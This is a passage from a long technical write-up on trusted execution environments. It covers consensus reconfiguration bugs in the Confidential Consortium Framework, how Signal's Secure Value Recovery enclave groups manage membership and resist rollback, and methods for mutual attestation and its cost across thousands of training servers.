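Suppose C is the leader when the voting set changes from A, B and C to C, D and E. C writes the reconfiguration entry and the signature after it, and sends both to D and E. Its messages then stop for a while, before anything reaches A or B. A and D both stand for election in the next view. A still lists only the old set, and B votes for it. C and E vote for D.

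| Candidate | Votes | Old set (A, B, C) | New set (C, D, E) | All five nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | 2 of 3 | Not on A's list | Not on A's list |
| D | C, D, E | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |

The faulty code let D win with three votes out of five, so A and D would both have led in the same view. Under the correct rule, D loses because C is the only node in the old set that votes for it, and A is the only leader.

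Two leaders in one view are dangerous because an entry's number consists only of its view and position. A follower accepts new entries if the entry just before them in its own ledger has the expected number. If A and D both write entries in the same view, two different entries can have the same number. B could then add D's entries to a history that A wrote, and no check would fail.

Finding this bug took 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine. The team then reproduced the failure in ordinary tests and fixed it.

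According to Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, the bug was harmless in production because the operators had always added and removed nodes one at a time. If A, B and C add only D, a candidate needs three votes out of four under the faulty rule, and at least two of those come from the old set. Two votes are also a majority of the old set, so a second leader cannot win. If the members had instead admitted three new nodes with one proposal, for example during a code update, a candidate would have needed four votes out of six. Three could have come from the new nodes and one from A, and B and C could then have elected another leader.

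The team found the early-retirement bug much later because the tests used a simple stand-in for the code that changes membership, and the specification left out the same details. When the team made both more realistic, simulation produced sequences in which a retiring node stopped responding before its retirement was visible to every future leader. The remaining nodes then waited for a majority of the old set, but too few of its nodes were still responding, so the service could never continue. Howard and colleagues had described the two-step retirement in 2023, but the code did not keep retiring nodes responding for long enough. The developers fixed the bug with the framework's existing mechanism for shutting down retired nodes safely.

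### Speed during a replacement and in normal use

In their 2023 experiment, Howard and colleagues replaced the crashed leader n0 with n3. While the service had no leader, reads from n1 became faster because n1 no longer had to process a leader's messages.

Until the change committed, n1 and n2 both had to stay up because they were the only majority left in the old set. They were also a majority of the new set, so the new node n3 was not essential. Writes also continued after the vote, and the ledger grew by about another 1,750 entries before the entry that marked n0 as Retired.

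In normal use, the five-node C++ service that handled 64,800 writes a second on SGX could answer 881,000 reads a second. A JavaScript version of the same application, a simple message log, handled 15,700 writes and 90,700 reads a second. The workload was light, with 20-character messages, and each node had a 16-core virtual machine. Reads are much faster because any node can answer them from its own copy of the data, while only the leader executes writes. Adding nodes therefore increases read capacity but not write capacity.

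Fast reads can occasionally be out of date. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues also wrote a specification of what users can observe, and in four seconds the model checker found a case where a leader that had not yet learned of its replacement answered a read without including a write that had already committed. This can happen only if a leader loses an election while still running, which is rare. The developers do not plan to change this behavior because they consider the weaker guarantee sufficient for most applications.

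Signatures determine how quickly entries commit. In a test with one node and one user, the node answered most writes in 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, but about one in a hundred triggered a signature and took 2.3 milliseconds. A service that signs less often can handle more writes, but users wait longer for confirmation that an entry has committed, as do operators replacing a node.

### Recovery after the loss of a majority

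A service that has lost its quorum cannot admit replacements, so the operators and members have to use disaster recovery to start a new service from a copy of the old ledger. Microsoft's *Ledger and Snapshots* explains that every node keeps its own copy and that one copy is enough. Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* advises operators to wait before starting this process until they are confident that the service will not recover by itself. The new service has a new identity, and every user needs its certificate.

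1. The operators start one or more nodes in recovery mode, each with a copy of the ledger. The nodes read the public entries, which are not encrypted.
2. If the copies differ in length, the operators continue with the one whose signed entries go furthest. In Microsoft's example, one copy reaches entry 243 and the other entry 203, so the operators keep the first node and shut down the second. Other nodes can then join as usual.
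3. The members vote on whether to accept the recovered service. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, the proposal must contain both the old and the new service identity. The approval therefore applies only to this recovery, and the ledger shows when the identity changed.
4. Enough members submit their recovery shares, and the nodes use them to decrypt the private entries. The service accepts no new transactions until a quorum of nodes has finished.

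The recovery shares are pieces of the wrapping key. This key encrypts the ledger secret, which is the ledger's own encryption key, and the ledger stores the encrypted result. The service splits the wrapping key into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them can rebuild it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. It encrypts each share with one member's public key and stores it on the ledger. During recovery, a member downloads their share, decrypts it and submits it to the new service. Once an enclave has *k* shares, it rebuilds the wrapping key and decrypts the ledger secret.

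Members choose *k* by vote. In a consortium of five members, if *k* is five, a single lost key makes the private entries unreadable after a disaster. If *k* is two, any two members who obtain a copy of the ledger can decrypt it on an ordinary computer, without an enclave and without a vote appearing on the ledger. If *k* is three, the consortium can lose two keys and still recover the entries, and three members would have to collude to read the data in secret. The service issues new shares whenever a member with a share joins or leaves, or when it replaces the ledger secret.

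Disaster recovery can also lose committed entries. An entry that the service had confirmed disappears if the majority of nodes that held it are lost and the only surviving copies of the ledger come from other nodes. Users can tell from the service's new identity that this may have happened, but not which entries are missing.

The operators also choose which copy to start from. The signatures on the ledger prevent them from changing an entry, but not from cutting entries off the end, so a dishonest operator could present an old copy and claim that the newer ones were lost. A user with a receipt for a later entry could prove that it had existed, so it would help members to ask users for their most recent receipts before voting to accept a recovery.

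## How Signal's enclave groups replace their own members

The messaging service Signal runs groups of enclaves whose software removes failed nodes and admits new ones by itself. In a service built on the Confidential Consortium Framework, people normally have to vote on a crashed node's replacement, and if too many nodes crash, people also have to submit recovery shares. Signal's groups need neither, but if a whole group fails, nobody can recover its data.

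### What the groups protect

Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only users' devices hold the keys. A user who loses their phone would also lose their account information if no other copy of the key existed. Signal's Secure Value Recovery service (SVR) therefore stores a secret for each user, which the user can retrieve with a PIN. The secret protects data such as account settings, contact lists and group memberships. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the service. Two of the paper's five authors are at Signal.

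A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone who can guess without limit will find it. The enclaves count the guesses for each user and delete the stored secret when the count reaches a small limit. Users must also log in before guessing, for example with a code sent by text message, so that strangers can't use up someone else's guesses. But Signal runs the login server, so only the count in the enclaves protects users against Signal's own staff and the cloud provider.

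The service keeps its database only in enclave memory so that the operator cannot reset the count of PIN guesses. An enclave can save data to disk by "sealing" it, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same enclave on the same machine can obtain. If Signal's enclaves sealed the database, the operator could not read the file but could keep an old copy. They could then try a few PINs, restart the enclave with the copy from before those guesses, and repeat until one worked.

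A node that stops loses its copy of the data for good, so the service depends on several nodes holding copies in different places. The Confidential Consortium Framework also treats nodes as ephemeral, but it keeps an encrypted ledger on disk, from which the operators and members can restart the service.

### Two versions of the service

SVR2 runs one group of nodes on Intel SGX. SVR3 splits each user's secret across three groups, each on a different vendor's hardware in a different company's cloud. Connell and colleagues describe SVR2 as a transitional system that already used SVR3's protocol for replicating data, so most of what follows about membership applies to both.

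Signal has clearly used SVR2 in production. By October 2023 it had replaced the original service, according to Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)*. SVR3's status is less clear. In 2024 Connell and colleagues wrote that Signal was still deploying the full system. Signal's *Releases*, the notes for the code library in its apps, lists support for production SVR3 enclaves in version 0.49.0, from around the same time. But a library can support a service that the apps don't yet use, and Signal retired an old SVR2 enclave in February 2025, which suggests that newer SVR2 enclaves remained in use. SVR3's three-vendor design therefore seems to have been built, but these sources don't confirm that users rely on it.

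According to Signal, by July 2025 the library also included functions for SVR-B, a related service that returns a token an app needs to decrypt a user's backup.

### How a node joins

Connell and colleagues describe the following steps.

1. Signal's staff start a new machine and direct it to a discovery service, which lists the nodes of the existing group. If no group exists, the new node registers one.
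2. The new node chooses one of the listed nodes as its peer and checks that the peer's measurement matches its own. If the measurements differ, the node cannot join.
3. The two enclaves open an encrypted channel. They change its keys as they go, so that someone who recorded the traffic and later stole a key could not decrypt all of it.
4. The new node asks to join, and its peer sends it the log and the whole database.
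5. The new node becomes a non-voting member. It receives every update and can take requests from users, which it forwards to the leader, but it does not count towards the quorum.
6. If the group has fewer voting nodes than its target, the leader proposes to promote a non-voting node. The change needs a quorum of the voting nodes.

Every node in a group runs the same program, so each can use its own measurement as the reference value for the others. Enclaves running different programs need another source for that value. The discovery service does not have to be trustworthy, because if it directed the new node to a machine running other code, the check in the second step would fail.

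The transfer in the fourth step is large. In a test with 100 million users, each node used 18.5 gigabytes of memory, or 185 bytes per user. At that rate, a node for 500 million users would have to receive about 93 gigabytes before it could vote. A group that keeps a few non-voting nodes up to date has already completed this transfer when a voting node fails.

Signal's nodes accept any enclave that can reach the group and whose measurement matches the approved code, without a human vote. Signal's staff decide only when and where to start machines. In a framework service, by contrast, members approve each enclave's key. In the running example, a rule like Signal's would let a restarted training server rejoin without waiting for a vote.

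Signal's protocol does not check who owns a machine or where it is. Someone who can read the memory of a working TEE could add their own machine and extract every user's data. The same risk exists in a framework service whose operators can add nodes without a vote.

Users also have no record of which members joined a group. In the full version of their paper, Connell and colleagues suggest, as future work, a public transparency log where users could follow changes to a group's membership.

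### How a silent node leaves

If the leader hears nothing from a voting node for longer than a set time, it starts a membership change that makes the node non-voting. If the silence continues past another timeout, the leader removes the node from the group. The demotion leaves the group with fewer voting nodes than its target, so the leader promotes a non-voting node. Signal's staff only have to start new machines often enough to keep some in reserve. Signal lists this "self-healing" among its reasons for building SVR2.

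The two timeouts separate temporary faults from permanent ones. A node that briefly loses its network connection still has the database in memory. If it returns before the second timeout, it presumably stays in the group and can become a voting node again. Removing it immediately would force it to repeat the full transfer.

An operator who controls the network can make a healthy node appear unresponsive, so that the group replaces it. The replacement runs the same code, so the operator learns nothing unless they can also break into the new machine. But they can stop the service by cutting off enough nodes at once, because a group without a quorum cannot demote its missing nodes or promote new ones.

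### Larger quorums against rollback

Keeping data in memory does not stop every rollback. An attacker with physical access to a server can fit a device between the processor and its memory, record the encrypted contents and put them back later. The processor accepts the old data because it was valid at that address.

An attacker who can restore a node's earlier memory could defeat ordinary Raft. Suppose nodes A, B, C, D and E form a group with A as leader. A records the attacker's PIN guess as entry 100, the others copy it, and A answers the attacker. The attacker then restores A's memory to its state before entry 100 and submits another guess, which A also records as entry 100. Raft's followers check only positions and views, so they accept the new entry, and the count of guesses never rises. The original SVR used ordinary Raft and was open to this attack.

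Signal's version of Raft adds three protections. One is a hash chain, in which each entry's identifier includes a hash of its contents and of the previous entry's identifier. Followers recompute this hash and reject any entry that does not fit their own log, including A's second entry 100.

The attacker could still bypass the nodes that have a record of the guess. Suppose A, B and C hold entry 100, which is enough for a majority of five. The attacker rolls back C and cuts off A and B. C, D and E now form a majority without the entry, and they can elect a leader that accepts the guess again. Larger quorums, which Connell and colleagues call supermajorities, prevent this. The group chooses *s*, the maximum number of rolled-back nodes it will tolerate, and sets the quorum size so that any two quorums share more than *s* nodes. At least one node in both quorums then still has the entry.

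The last protection, a promise round, keeps nodes from deleting entries. In ordinary Raft, a follower may delete an uncommitted entry if a new leader's log differs. In Signal's version, once a quorum has acknowledged an entry, the leader marks it as promised and tells the followers in its next message. Nodes never delete a promised entry, and it counts as committed only after a quorum has promised it. This takes an extra exchange of messages, which WhatsApp's key recovery system, built on ordinary Raft, does not need. Connell and colleagues use the promise and the hash chain to prove that, if an attacker rolls back at most *s* nodes, no node ever applies two different entries at the same position. Their proof covers a TLA+ specification but not the C++ code, and code is where the developers of the Confidential Consortium Framework found their six bugs.

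With *m* voting nodes, the quorum is ⌊(*m* + *s*)/2⌋ + 1. Signal's production groups have seven nodes and *s* = 2, so the quorum is ⌊4.5⌋ + 1 = 5. Any two quorums share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 nodes. If an attacker rolls back two of them, the third still has a record of the guess.

A group of *m* nodes can lose *m* minus its quorum to crashes. The production groups can lose two, compared with three under an ordinary majority. Connell and colleagues give the limit as ⌊(*m* − *s*)/2⌋, which is one too high whenever *m* − *s* is even. The correct formula is ⌊(*m* − *s* − 1)/2⌋.

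| Nodes (*m*) | Rollbacks allowed (*s*) | Quorum | Smallest overlap | Crashes tolerated | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 (production) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 (staging) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The error affects the groups on Signal's staging (test) system but not the production groups. The staging groups have five nodes and *s* = 1, so by the formula they should survive two crashes, but two crashes would leave three nodes, one short of the quorum of four. These groups could also raise *s* to 2 without tolerating fewer crashes, since the quorum would stay at four.

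Each enclave's attestation includes the value of *s*, so a user's app can refuse to connect to a group whose value is lower than the app expects. This stops an operator from quietly returning to ordinary majorities.

An attacker might leave the log alone and restore an old copy of just the memory that holds one user's guess count. To detect this, each node keeps a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose top value, the root, depends on everything below it. The tree covers the users' records, the latest committed log entry and a counter of how much of the log the node has applied. Before the node answers a guess, it checks that the user's record, the log entry and the counter all lead to the same root. To restore an old record, the attacker would also have to restore the old log, and the larger quorums protect against that.

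This check assumes that an attacker can replace memory only in whole pages. SVR3's Intel and AMD chips encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and an attacker on the memory bus may be able to replay single blocks. Connell and colleagues describe a remedy for both kinds of chip, in which the node repeats a critical calculation if anything interrupts it. They estimate that this would add at most 36.6 milliseconds to a request. In 2024 they had no equivalent for Amazon's Nitro enclaves. Because the code assumed page-sized replacement, it protected against physical rollback less well in practice than the proof suggests.

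### New code and new microcode

Signal's nodes share data only with enclaves that have the same measurement. Old and new versions of the code therefore cannot exchange data, so an updated group starts empty. The members of a framework service can instead vote to let a new version join the old group and copy its secrets.

The users' apps move the data instead. Each app contains a list of the measurements, platform versions and group settings it accepts. When Signal updates the enclave, it releases a new version of the app with the new measurement on its list. The updated app takes the user's secret from the phone's storage, or recovers it from the old group if necessary, and saves it to the new group. A new release takes about 90 days to reach all users, so both groups run during that time. Signal then retires the old group, as it did with the SVR2 enclave in February 2025.

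Running two groups side by side is affordable because they are small. Connell and colleagues estimate that a full SVR3 deployment for 500 million users, with seven nodes in each of three clouds, would cost about $37,700 a month at list prices. Running a second deployment for 90 days would therefore add about $113,000.

This method takes away server operators' power to move secrets. A malicious administrator could start a group with leaky code, but users' apps would not connect to it and the existing nodes would not send it any data. To succeed, the administrator would also have to get a changed app onto users' phones. Signal as a company could do this, because it writes both the app and the enclave code. As a safeguard, Signal publishes the code for both, and Connell and colleagues rely on outsiders to examine it. This protects users only if someone examines the code before a bad version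 reaches them.

Updates to a processor's microcode do not change the measurement, but they still require new nodes because installing them means restarting the machine, which erases its memory. Signal therefore adds a node on patched hardware, waits for it to receive the data, and shuts down an old one, repeating this until it has replaced the whole group. For seven nodes and 500 million users, the transfers would total about 650 gigabytes.

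### Three hardware vendors

Large quorums help against rollback but not against a flaw that lets an attacker read enclave memory. Every node in a group holds all the group's data, so an attacker would need to compromise only one. Researchers have found such flaws in secure hardware many times, and Connell and colleagues expect more. SVR3 therefore runs one group on Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, one on AMD SEV-SNP in Google's and one on Nitro in Amazon's. According to Signal, the AMD group also ran in Microsoft's cloud in an earlier version, and was moved so that no company hosted two of the three groups.

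The groups do not communicate with one another. When a user saves a secret, each group creates its own key for that user. To recover the secret, the phone sends each group a disguised form of the PIN. The group applies its key to this input and returns the result, but cannot determine the PIN or whether it was correct. The phone needs the results from all three groups to reconstruct the secret. An attacker who has broken two groups still needs a result from the third, which deletes its key after a fixed number of requests.

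If each of *n* groups allows *u* requests and each guess requires results from *t* + 1 groups, an attacker gets at most ⌊*nu*/(*t* + 1)⌋ guesses. SVR3 has *n* = 3 and *t* = 2, so the limit is *u*. If any two groups were enough, an attacker could spread guesses among the three, and a limit of ten requests per group would allow 15 guesses. An attacker who broke all three groups could test PINs on their own computer without any limit and would quickly find a short one.

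Needing all three groups makes recovery less reliable. If one cloud has an outage, no user can recover a secret until it ends, and if one group permanently loses its quorum, the keys in the other two are useless. Signal could require only two of the groups, but a user's secret would then be at risk if two vendors' systems had flaws. Using three groups adds little delay. In a test on the staging system, saving a secret took 365 milliseconds on average, with about 30% of that spent on attestation, and recovery took almost as long.

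An attacker must break all three groups between two replacements of a user's keys, but not necessarily at the same time. The attacker could copy the keys from one group, wait for Signal to fix the flaw, and break another group later. The old keys stay useful until the user's app replaces them, which in 2024 required the user to enter their PIN again. Connell and colleagues wrote in the conference version of their paper that the attacker must break all three groups at the same time, and corrected this in the full version.

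A bug in the shared enclave code could also affect all three groups at once. The three kinds of hardware don't offer equal protection. For Nitro, Connell and colleagues mention memory encryption only on Amazon's Graviton chips. In June 2024, SVR3's Nitro group ran on Intel-based machines, and Signal was still considering a move to Graviton.

### Losing secrets instead of leaking them

In SVR2 and SVR3, Signal accepts the loss of data to reduce the risk of a leak. According to the project's documentation, Signal would "happily discard every secret in the system" to avoid exposing one. The group has no disaster recovery, because someone could steal or roll back any backup. If three of the seven nodes in a production group crash before the leader can replace any of them, the remaining four cannot form a quorum. They still hold the data in memory, but under the protocol they cannot answer any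 requests.

Such a loss would not affect most users, because their phones keep a copy of the secret and the app can save it to a new group. It would matter only to people who lose their phone after the group fails and before the app saves the secret again.

Connell and colleagues considered keeping the encrypted log outside the enclaves, which would reduce the amount of enclave code that users have to trust. But every node would then need a shared key to read the log, and that key would be a new single point of failure. The nodes would have to change it regularly and whenever the membership changed. The current design has no such key, because the data exists only in the nodes' memory and on the encrypted channels between them.

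A training job could not accept the same risk for its checkpoints unless someone else held a copy of the key. If the only copies were in an enclave group's memory, losing the group's quorum would make every checkpoint unreadable, and no user's phone could supply the key again. The model's owner could keep a copy offline, but anyone with access to that copy could decrypt the checkpoints without attestation.

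## How enclaves attest each other without a coordinator

Signal's nodes run the same program, so each can check the others against its own measurement. Enclaves that run different programs cannot do this. Suppose enclave A trains a model, enclave B stores its checkpoints, and each must check the other before they exchange data. A's developers put B's measurement in A's code, which changes A's measurement. B's developers then put A's new measurement in B's code, which changes B's measurement and makes the one stored in A wrong. Correcting A changes its measurement again, so the corrections never end.

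Imamura calls this the reference-value bootstrapping problem. It arises only when the checks form a loop. If A checks B but B doesn't check A, the developers can finish B first and then copy its measurement into A. If A and B check each other, the developers can't finish either one first, and cryptographic hashes make it infeasible to search for two programs that contain each other's hashes.

### Storing the expected value outside the code

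Developers can avoid the loop by building one image that contains the code for every role. A setting chosen at launch determines a node's role, and the node includes that setting in its attestation report. Its peers must then be able to tell from the source code that the program reports the setting correctly and cannot switch roles later. Every node also carries code that it never runs, and a change to any role changes every node's measurement. These drawbacks would matter little in the running example, because all 2,048 servers do the same work. A single image would suit a small checkpoint store less well, because the store's image would have to include all the training software.

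On Intel SGX, A can instead check who signed B. An SGX report includes a hash of the developer's public key, which stays the same when the code changes. But *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) points out that the developer's old enclaves also pass this check, including any with known vulnerabilities. Members would also have to trust the developer not to sign harmful code, which doesn't suit parties that distrust one another.

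A third party can also supply the expected measurements. Imamura describes a notary service, proposed in a guide to Amazon's Nitro enclaves, that publishes a measurement after *K* of *N* authorised signers have approved it. Apache Teaclave, a platform for SGX, needs no online service because its enclaves contain the public keys of trusted auditors and load measurements that the auditors have signed. In both designs, the signers can approve any code. In the Confidential Consortium Framework, the consortium members who vote on the list of approved code act as the third party.

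The remaining place is a launch-time configuration field. AMD's host data is one such field, and Intel TDX and SGX have their own. The measurement does not cover the field, but the attestation report includes it, and nobody can change it while the enclave runs. Suppose B's code contains A's measurement, and the operator writes B's measurement into A's field at launch. A malicious operator could instead write the measurement of their own program, and A would trust that program without being able to tell. But B accepts A only if the field in A's report contains B's measurement, so it would reject A, and A would have none of B's secrets to leak.

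Configuration fields can also hold a hash of a longer document. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an inference service that uses attested configuration data to fix its container images, startup commands and mounted storage. In the Decent platform, which Imamura also discusses, each SGX enclave loads a list of measurements after launch, and two enclaves accept each other only if their lists are identical. This catches an operator who gives one enclave a different list, but not an operator who starts a whole group with the same bad list. Users therefore have to know the correct list before they connect.

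### MAGE

MAGE, by Chen and Zhang, lets enclaves calculate one another's measurements from data in their own images. It relies on the order in which SGX hashes an enclave. The hardware uses SHA-256, which processes its input in 64-byte blocks and keeps a 32-byte running state. Anyone who has the state at some point, the number of bytes processed so far and the remaining input can finish the calculation. MAGE puts the part that all enclaves share at the end, so each enclave already has the remaining input for the others.

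For two enclaves, let *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>B</sub> be their code and data, and let *F*(*P*, *T*) be the result of continuing a hash from state *P* through the data *T* and then finishing it.

1. A's developers calculate *P*<sub>A</sub>, the running state after *C*<sub>A</sub>. B's developers calculate *P*<sub>B</sub> in the same way.
2. They exchange these values and add an identical table, *T* = (*P*<sub>A</sub>, *P*<sub>B</sub>), to the end of both enclaves.
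3. When A starts, the hardware hashes *C*<sub>A</sub> and then *T*, so A's measurement is *F*(*P*<sub>A</sub>, *T*). B's is *F*(*P*<sub>B</sub>, *T*).
4. To check B, A reads *P*<sub>B</sub> from its table and calculates *F*(*P*<sub>B</sub>, *T*). It can do this because its own copy of *T* is the same as B's. B checks A in the same way.

The loop disappears because *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> depend only on the code before the table. If an operator replaced *P*<sub>B</sub> in A's table with the state of a malicious program, A's measurement would change, and the real B would reject A.

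Each table entry takes 48 bytes: 32 for the running state, 8 for the number of bytes hashed and 8 for the table's position in memory. A 4-kilobyte page therefore holds 85 entries. With one such page, MAGE added 62 kilobytes to an enclave, most of it code for calculating measurements. On a laptop, an enclave calculated one measurement in 21.7 microseconds. A group with 2,048 different programs would need 25 pages, but the servers in the running example all run the same program and could share one entry.

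MAGE is harder to deploy than these figures suggest because every machine needs a modified loader. SGX normally loads other pages after an enclave's data, but MAGE's table must load last. Chen and Zhang outline an alternative for standard loaders, in which the enclave fetches the later pages from untrusted storage and checks them against a stored hash. They also expect MAGE to work on AMD's protected virtual machines, but they built it only for SGX.

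A change to any program changes the table, so the developers have to rebuild and restart every enclave in the group. Chen and Zhang intended this because they think members should inspect a new version before they trust it. But MAGE doesn't require anyone to publish source code, and an enclave can't tell from a hash what its peer's program does, so members have to inspect the programs before they agree on the table.

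*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, checked by the Rocq theorem prover, for a model of MAGE. In the model, enclave A signs the number 42, enclave B signs 43, and arbitrary hostile code carries the messages between them. The proof shows that if each enclave's check succeeds, the number it received is the right one. The model covers two enclaves on one machine whose design differs from SGX. It also assumes that the hash of two pieces of memory together can be computed from their separate hashes. SHA-256 does not have this property, which is why MAGE needs the running hash state. The proof therefore supports the idea behind MAGE but does not verify the SGX implementation.

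### Programs that can rebuild one another

Imamura's method, published in August 2026, gives each enclave its peers' source code instead of their hash states. Two enclaves, A and B, can both contain enough information to reconstruct the two programs. They cannot contain full copies of each other's source, because each copy would have to include the other.

The basis is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. It implies that a program can always be written so that it has access to its own source code. A version for several programs covers mutual attestation. Let *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>k</sub> describe what *k* programs should do when they know the source of the whole group. Then there are programs *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>k</sub> such that, for every input *x*,

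φ<sub>e<sub>i</sub></sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>i</sub>(*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>k</sub>, *x*),

where φ<sub>e</sub> is the function that program *e* computes. The theorem also provides a procedure for constructing these programs.

Imamura's tools automate that procedure for Python and for Nix, a language for describing software builds. The developer writes a template for each program, with a placeholder such as `__NODE2` wherever B's source should appear. Each tool packs all the templates into one block of data and puts the same block in every program, with a short function that can reassemble any member's source. The function inserts its own copy of the block where the block belongs in that source, so the block never has to contain itself. In the Nitro test, templates totalling 0.9 kilobytes became two programs of 3.4 kilobytes each.

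If the deployed file is the source itself, such as a Python script, A hashes B's reconstructed source to get the expected measurement. If B runs as a compiled image, A must first build the image from that source, and the result must match the deployed image bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ in details such as timestamps, so the developers need a reproducible build process.

Rebuilding the peer's image takes most of the time. On Nitro enclaves with two virtual processors each, an enclave took about 0.07 seconds to reconstruct and hash its peer's source, and 6.85 seconds to rebuild the peer's image and calculate its measurement. The enclaves in this test did almost nothing else. A training image with GPU drivers and machine-learning libraries would probably take much longer to rebuild, and each server would need the build tools and all their inputs inside its enclave.

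Another TEE could build the image in advance and sign a statement that it came from a particular source. A would check this statement against the source it had reconstructed, but would then have to trust the hardware that produced the statement. If the build ran on a different type of TEE, this would add a vendor to the list A must trust.

The extra work lets an enclave or an auditor reconstruct the source of the whole group from any one member and confirm that every program checks its peers. The developers would have to share that source with everyone in the group, which may rule out proprietary code. The method removes the need for a third party to supply measurements, but the developers still choose what goes into the templates. In Imamura's Nitro test, the enclaves calculated each other's measurements but did not exchange reports.

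### Tying the report to the connection

An enclave that checks for the right measurement can still send its secrets to the wrong program. Suppose enclave B sends a checkpoint key over TLS to any enclave that passes attestation. The operator runs their own program, X, alongside a genuine enclave, A. When B connects to X and sends a nonce, X passes the nonce to A and forwards A's genuine report to B. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, so B sends the key. X can decrypt it because the TLS connection ends at X, and the operator gets the key without breaking into any TEE.

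To prevent this, each enclave includes data specific to the connection in its report. Chen and Zhang give an example that uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each party combines its own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret. A sends B its public key, a nonce and a report containing a hash of both. B checks the report and replies with its own public key and a report containing a hash of both public keys and the nonce. If X replaced either public key with its own, the hash in the report would no longer match.

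In TLS, the enclaves can exchange reports during the handshake that sets up the connection or immediately after it. Imamura's Python prototype exchanges them after the handshake, but uses its own key exchange instead of TLS. Each node's report contains a hash of the nonce, both public keys and a value derived from the shared secret. Noise, a framework for building simpler handshakes than TLS's, gives both ends a hash of everything they have exchanged, which they can put in their reports in the same way.

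The private key must also stay inside the enclave. If an approved image loaded its TLS key from the host's disk, the operator could read the key and take over the connection, even though the measurement and the report were correct. The enclave's program must also choose what goes into the report, or the operator could have it attest to X's public key.

Even with a correctly bound report, a server cannot tell how many copies of a program are running. Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese found this gap in *πRA* when they analysed MAGE formally. In their example, an enclave answers 5 the first time and 6 every time after that, so a client that asks twice should never receive 5 twice. If an attacker starts a second copy and sends it the second question, the client receives 5 twice, each time with valid attestation.

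The client can prevent this by keeping one session with one copy. But if it receives the answers through two other enclaves, each may be in a session with a different copy, so they all have to agree on one copy. In the training job, 2,048 servers share a measurement, so the measurement alone can't show whether the operator has started a second copy of one server. The members also need an agreed list of one public key per server.

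### The cost at 2,048 servers

If each of 2,048 servers attested every other server, there would be 2,048 × 2,047 / 2 = 2,096,128 pairs. Each server in a pair has to verify the other, so there would be about 4.2 million checks.

*GroupTEE* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for these operations on Alibaba's cloud. On Intel TDX, an enclave took 3.2 milliseconds to generate evidence and 25.2 milliseconds to verify it. At that rate, each of the 2,048 servers would spend about 52 seconds verifying its peers, plus 7 seconds if it generated new evidence for each one. A server could shorten this by running the checks on several processor cores, so the delay would hardly matter at the start of a run that lasts weeks. However, the estimate leaves out the GPUs. If each server also had eight GPU reports, every server would have to check 18,423 reports in total, and GPU evidence was not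 timed.

Replacing a failed server adds 2,047 pairs to verify. If the new server verified its peers one at a time while the job waited, the 52-second delay would waste about 235 GPU-hours. That is less than a tenth of the 2,700 GPU-hours the job could lose by going back ten minutes to its last checkpoint. Spare servers could avoid most of this delay by verifying the others in advance.

GroupTEE saves work by having each enclave generate evidence only once per session. The enclaves agree on a group key, and each then sends the others a report containing a hash of that key, the list of members and a session number. For 2,048 servers on TDX, this would save only the 7 seconds spent generating evidence. On SGX, where generating evidence takes 40 milliseconds and verifying it takes 49, it would cut the time from about 181 seconds to 99. But each enclave still verifies all the others, and Zhang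 and colleagues tested groups of at most 128. Because every message in the key agreement includes the member list, replacing one server would presumably require a new session for everyone.

Changing the training code affects more servers than replacing one server does, because it changes which measurements every server should accept. The work this causes depends on where the expected values come from.

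| Source of the expected value | What a change to the training code requires |
|---|---|
| One image for all roles | Restart every server with the new image |
| Developer's signing key | Sign the new version; old versions also continue to pass |
| Third party's list | Get the new version approved and deliver the updated list to every server that checks it |
| Launch-time field | Restart every server that has the old value in its field |
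| MAGE | Rebuild and restart every program in the group |
| Recursion theorem | Rebuild and restart the whole group, or with Imamura's proposed refinement only the programs that depend on the changed one |

A full restart is easier for a training job than for a ledger, since the job already restarts from a checkpoint after many failures. But under a same-measurement rule like Signal's, enclaves running the old version can't pass the checkpoint key to the new version, so some other party has to.

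The servers can avoid most of the pairwise work by attesting once to a certificate issuer. Each server generates a key pair inside its enclave and sends the issuer its public key with its CPU and GPU evidence. The issuer checks the evidence and signs a short-lived certificate for that key. The other servers check only the certificate and that the server holds the matching private key. The issuer would verify 18,432 reports for the whole job, about as many as each server would check under the pairwise method. Based on Zhang and colleagues' timings for elliptic-curve operations on TDX, checking one signature should take about 0.6 milliseconds, so a newcomer could check 2,047 certificates in just over a second. After a code change, only the issuer's list of approved measurements has to change.

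GroupTEE also uses a certificate authority, but its members verify one another's fresh evidence in each session rather than relying on an earlier check that may be out of date. Both designs depend on the issuer, which Zhang and colleagues assume is honest and does not cooperate with attackers. With certificates alone, anyone who controls the signing key can admit any machine. A training cluster could reduce this risk by running the issuer in an enclave that every server attests, or in a replicated service whose members vote on the approved code. The issuer then becomes a coordinator that attests each node, which the methods without a third party were meant to avoid.

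The certificate's lifetime determines how long a server stays accepted after the issuer stops trusting it, and how long the job can run without the issuer. With one-hour certificates, the issuer would have to renew one about every 1.8 seconds, which is easy. But if it failed for more than an hour, every certificate would expire and all 16,384 GPUs would stop, even if the servers were healthy. A lifetime of several hours, with renewal starting long before expiry, would give the operators time to repair the issuer. If each certificate also named the job's current membership epoch, a server that the group left out of the next epoch could not use its old certificate to rejoin.

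## How key brokers release secrets to attested nodes

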